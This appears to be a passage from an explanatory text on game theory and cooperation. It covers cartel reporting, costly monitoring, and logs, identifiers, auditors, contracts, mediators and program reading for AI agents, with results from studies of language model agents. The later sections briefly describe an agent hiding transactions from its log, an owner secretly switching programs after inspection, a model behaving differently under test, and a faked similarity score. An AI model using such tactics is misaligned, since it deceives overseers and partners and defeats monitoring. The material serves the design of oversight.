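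Like the fines in the earlier examples, these forced purchases transfer profit between firms, but they also give each firm a reason to underreport its sales. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, each firm pays the others a fixed amount for every unit it reports selling, which removes the gain from undercutting them. The cartel is more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low, which discourages underreporting.

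In the simplest version, honest reporting by n patient firms is an equilibrium if

μ/(M−μ) > n−1,

where μ is average market demand and M is its maximum. With five firms and demand spread evenly over a range, the maximum must be less than five thirds of the minimum.

Keeping reports honest reduces the firms' profit in this model because demand is sometimes low even when everyone reports truthfully. The risk that collusion will collapse costs them a share (n−1)(M−μ)/μ of the extra profit it brings, however patient they are. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110, five firms lose 40 per cent of that extra profit and two firms lose 10 per cent. The loss would disappear if every firm knew the total demand, because the reports would not add up to that total if one were false, and the firms could punish everyone without knowing who had lied.

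Some firms did lie. One lysine producer later said it had given the others misleading figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Harrington and Skrzypacz nevertheless judge that the lysine agreement largely succeeded, and the European Commission found that the members of a carbonless paper cartel had reported their sales accurately. The authorities caught all of these cartels, so they may not be typical. The records also rarely show what would have happened if a firm had refused to pay, so the model's rule for collapse is partly conjecture.

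### Paying for a closer look

A player can sometimes find out exactly what a partner did, but only at a cost. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) studies players who can check in secret. If Ann is certain that Bob cooperated, she has no reason to check. Bob knows this, so he can cheat without fear of being caught.

In the two-round game between Ann and Bob, suppose Ann has no free signal but can pay to learn whether Bob cooperated in the first round. Bob defects in that round with a small probability q, and if he does, he chooses Bad in the second. If Ann learns that he defected, she can choose Bad too and get 1 instead of 0. Since this gain occurs with probability q, she would pay up to q for the check.

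Checking is worthwhile only if Ann's best action depends on what she learns. Random behaviour alone does not guarantee this. Against a generous tit-for-tat player, Ann does equally well by cooperating or defecting, whatever that player has done, so she would gain nothing by checking.

Miyagawa and colleagues still prove a folk theorem for checks of any cost. Their players check only occasionally. A check that costs 2 but happens once every 100 rounds costs an average of 0.02 per round. More expensive checks require more patient players. The players don't need to send messages, because they can communicate through actions that the others pay to observe. The theorem assumes that checks are always accurate and that each player's action affects at least one other player's free signal.

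### Logs, identifiers and auditors for AI agents

Designers of AI agents can often decide what the agents will observe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would link actions to particular agents, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. The repeated prisoner's dilemma can help estimate what such systems might achieve. The figures below for logs, identifiers and auditors are calculations from the running example, not experimental results.

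A shared activity log turns private monitoring into public monitoring and may also lower the error rate. For two agents that cannot pay fines, lowering the error rate helps more than sharing signals. If they share their signals but the error rate stays at 0.1, the simple public strategies described earlier earn at most 0.955. If the error rate falls to 0.01, generous tit-for-tat earns 0.996 even when the signals stay private, and detectability rises from 7 to 97.

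These gains depend on a complete log that the agent cannot edit. A log that the agent writes itself is only cheap talk. Receipts signed by its trading partners make it harder to invent transactions, but they do not reveal what the agent left out. Harrington and Skrzypacz note the same problem in cartels, where a firm can prove a sale with an invoice but cannot prove that it made no others. Comparing both sides' logs can reveal some omissions, unless the two sides have agreed to hide the transaction.

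Releasing the log with a delay may be better. In the five-round review described earlier, an agent that can follow the count will often know it can safely defect in the last round. Publishing only the final count removes this temptation and reveals less about the agent's clients.

An agent identifier links past conduct to future dealings, so a group can punish the agent that cheated instead of punishing everyone, as contagion strategies do. But a cheater can escape punishment if it can easily get a new name. Even if partners see every action exactly, a new name must cost at least g/δ, or 0.40 in the running example, to stop an agent from cheating and re-registering after every round. A permanent name also lets outsiders connect everything an agent does for its owner. And if the owner replaces the program behind the name, the old record may be a poor guide to how the new program will behave.

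Third-party attestation is a statement by an outsider about an agent's conduct or program. An auditor whose income does not depend on the result can play Carol's role in the three-player example, but an auditor that the agent's owner chooses and pays may be less impartial.

Audits can sustain cooperation while covering only a small share of rounds. If an audit always exposes a defection and cooperation then ends for good, auditing 4 per cent of rounds is enough at δ = 0.9, as it was for the sellers that detect price cuts, and 0.4 per cent is enough at δ = 0.99. If an audit costs as much as one round of cooperation earns, the average cost at δ = 0.9 is 0.04 per round. This is only slightly less than the 0.045 that generous tit-for-tat loses, so audits are more useful when signals are poor or agents are patient.

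An auditor can also certify which program an agent is running. Some processors can sign a digital fingerprint of the software they have loaded. For a language model, the fingerprint would also need to cover its instructions, tools and stored memory, since these affect its behaviour. The signed fingerprint would have to accompany each interaction, because the owner could switch programs after a one-off inspection.

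### Contracts and mediators

A contract can make cooperation the best action even in a single round by requiring a defector to pay the partner more than g. Someone must be able to establish what happened and collect the payment. If that person's evidence is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the payment must be about 0.45, like the fine described earlier. The agent's owner can be liable whatever program the agent runs, so a contract avoids the problem of a hidden switch.

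A mediator chooses actions for the players who delegate to it. It can cooperate on their behalf if everyone has delegated and defect otherwise. The players then don't need signals about each other's actions, but they must give the mediator control over their own actions and trust it to follow its published plan.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements with repetition and reputation. It tested six language model agents from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, in four dilemmas. Under repetition, the game continued with probability 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, the models changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent history. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which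 more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The averages for repetition, mediators and contracts are too uncertain to rank with confidence. The repetition average, for example, has a standard error of 0.14. The reputation results suggest that more information can reduce cooperation, because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

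The models designed the contracts and mediators themselves and then voted on them. In most games, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But the histories were accurate, and the software carried out every contract and mediator's plan exactly. The experiment shows that the models can often agree on useful rules, but it does not test what happens when they disagree about whether someone broke a rule.

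### Reading the partner's program

AI agents could also show each other their programs before they act. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the partner's program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by submitting something else, even if they meet only once. But two such programs will defect against each other if their code differs at all, even in a way that does not affect their behaviour.

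In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a more flexible program, which cooperates with a small probability p and otherwise does whatever its partner's program would do against it. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, until one simulated program cooperates unconditionally. Each program above it in the chain then copies that cooperation. At p = 0.01, this takes about 100 levels of simulation on average. A smaller p takes more computing time, but the program then cooperates less often with defectors. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its partner.

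It also shares tit-for-tat's weakness, because errors build up along the chain of simulations. In the running example, if each simulation gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1, two such programs with p = 0.01 would cooperate only 52 per cent of the time. With p = 0.6, they would cooperate 94 per cent of the time, and a partner would still do better by cooperating than by defecting.

Players who can read each other's programs know how their partner will act, so they do not have to rely on noisy signals about past actions and can cooperate without meeting again. But an owner who shows a cooperative program and secretly runs a defector gets 1.357 instead of 1. Only reliable attestation of which program is running, or a penalty of at least 0.357, can remove this temptation. Owners may also refuse to reveal a valuable model or a client's instructions. They could let others test the model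 without seeing how it works, but it might behave differently in a test.

### Signals of similarity

Agents that cannot read each other's programs may still learn how similar they are. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues model this with a number b, the probability that the partner would make the same change if an agent changed its strategy. In the running example, an agent that switches from cooperation to defection can then expect (1−b)(1+g), because with probability b its partner defects too. Cooperation is at least as good if

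b ≥ g/(1+g) = 0.26,

which is also the minimum discount factor for grim trigger under perfect monitoring. A high enough b can therefore do the work of repetition. The argument is controversial, because an agent's choice is evidence about what a similar partner will do but does not cause it. Someone who counts only the effects of their own action would still defect in a single round.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a score for how similar they were to their partner, then had them play a prisoner's dilemma once. Six of the models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent but never cooperated at higher scores.

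The source of the score had little effect on whether the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high, even when told that it was based on random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent.

Scores based on real tests were not much more dependable. When the score measured how often two models gave the same answers on a test of expert knowledge, the models achieved only about 2 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved 62 per cent when they instead read each other's answers and reasoning on that test and judged their similarity themselves.

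A similarity score reveals less about an agent than its full program does, but it is easier to fake. An agent that can obtain a false score gets 1.357 from a trusting partner, who loses 0.357. Even an accurate score describes only the program that was tested, so its value depends on proof that the same program is now playing.
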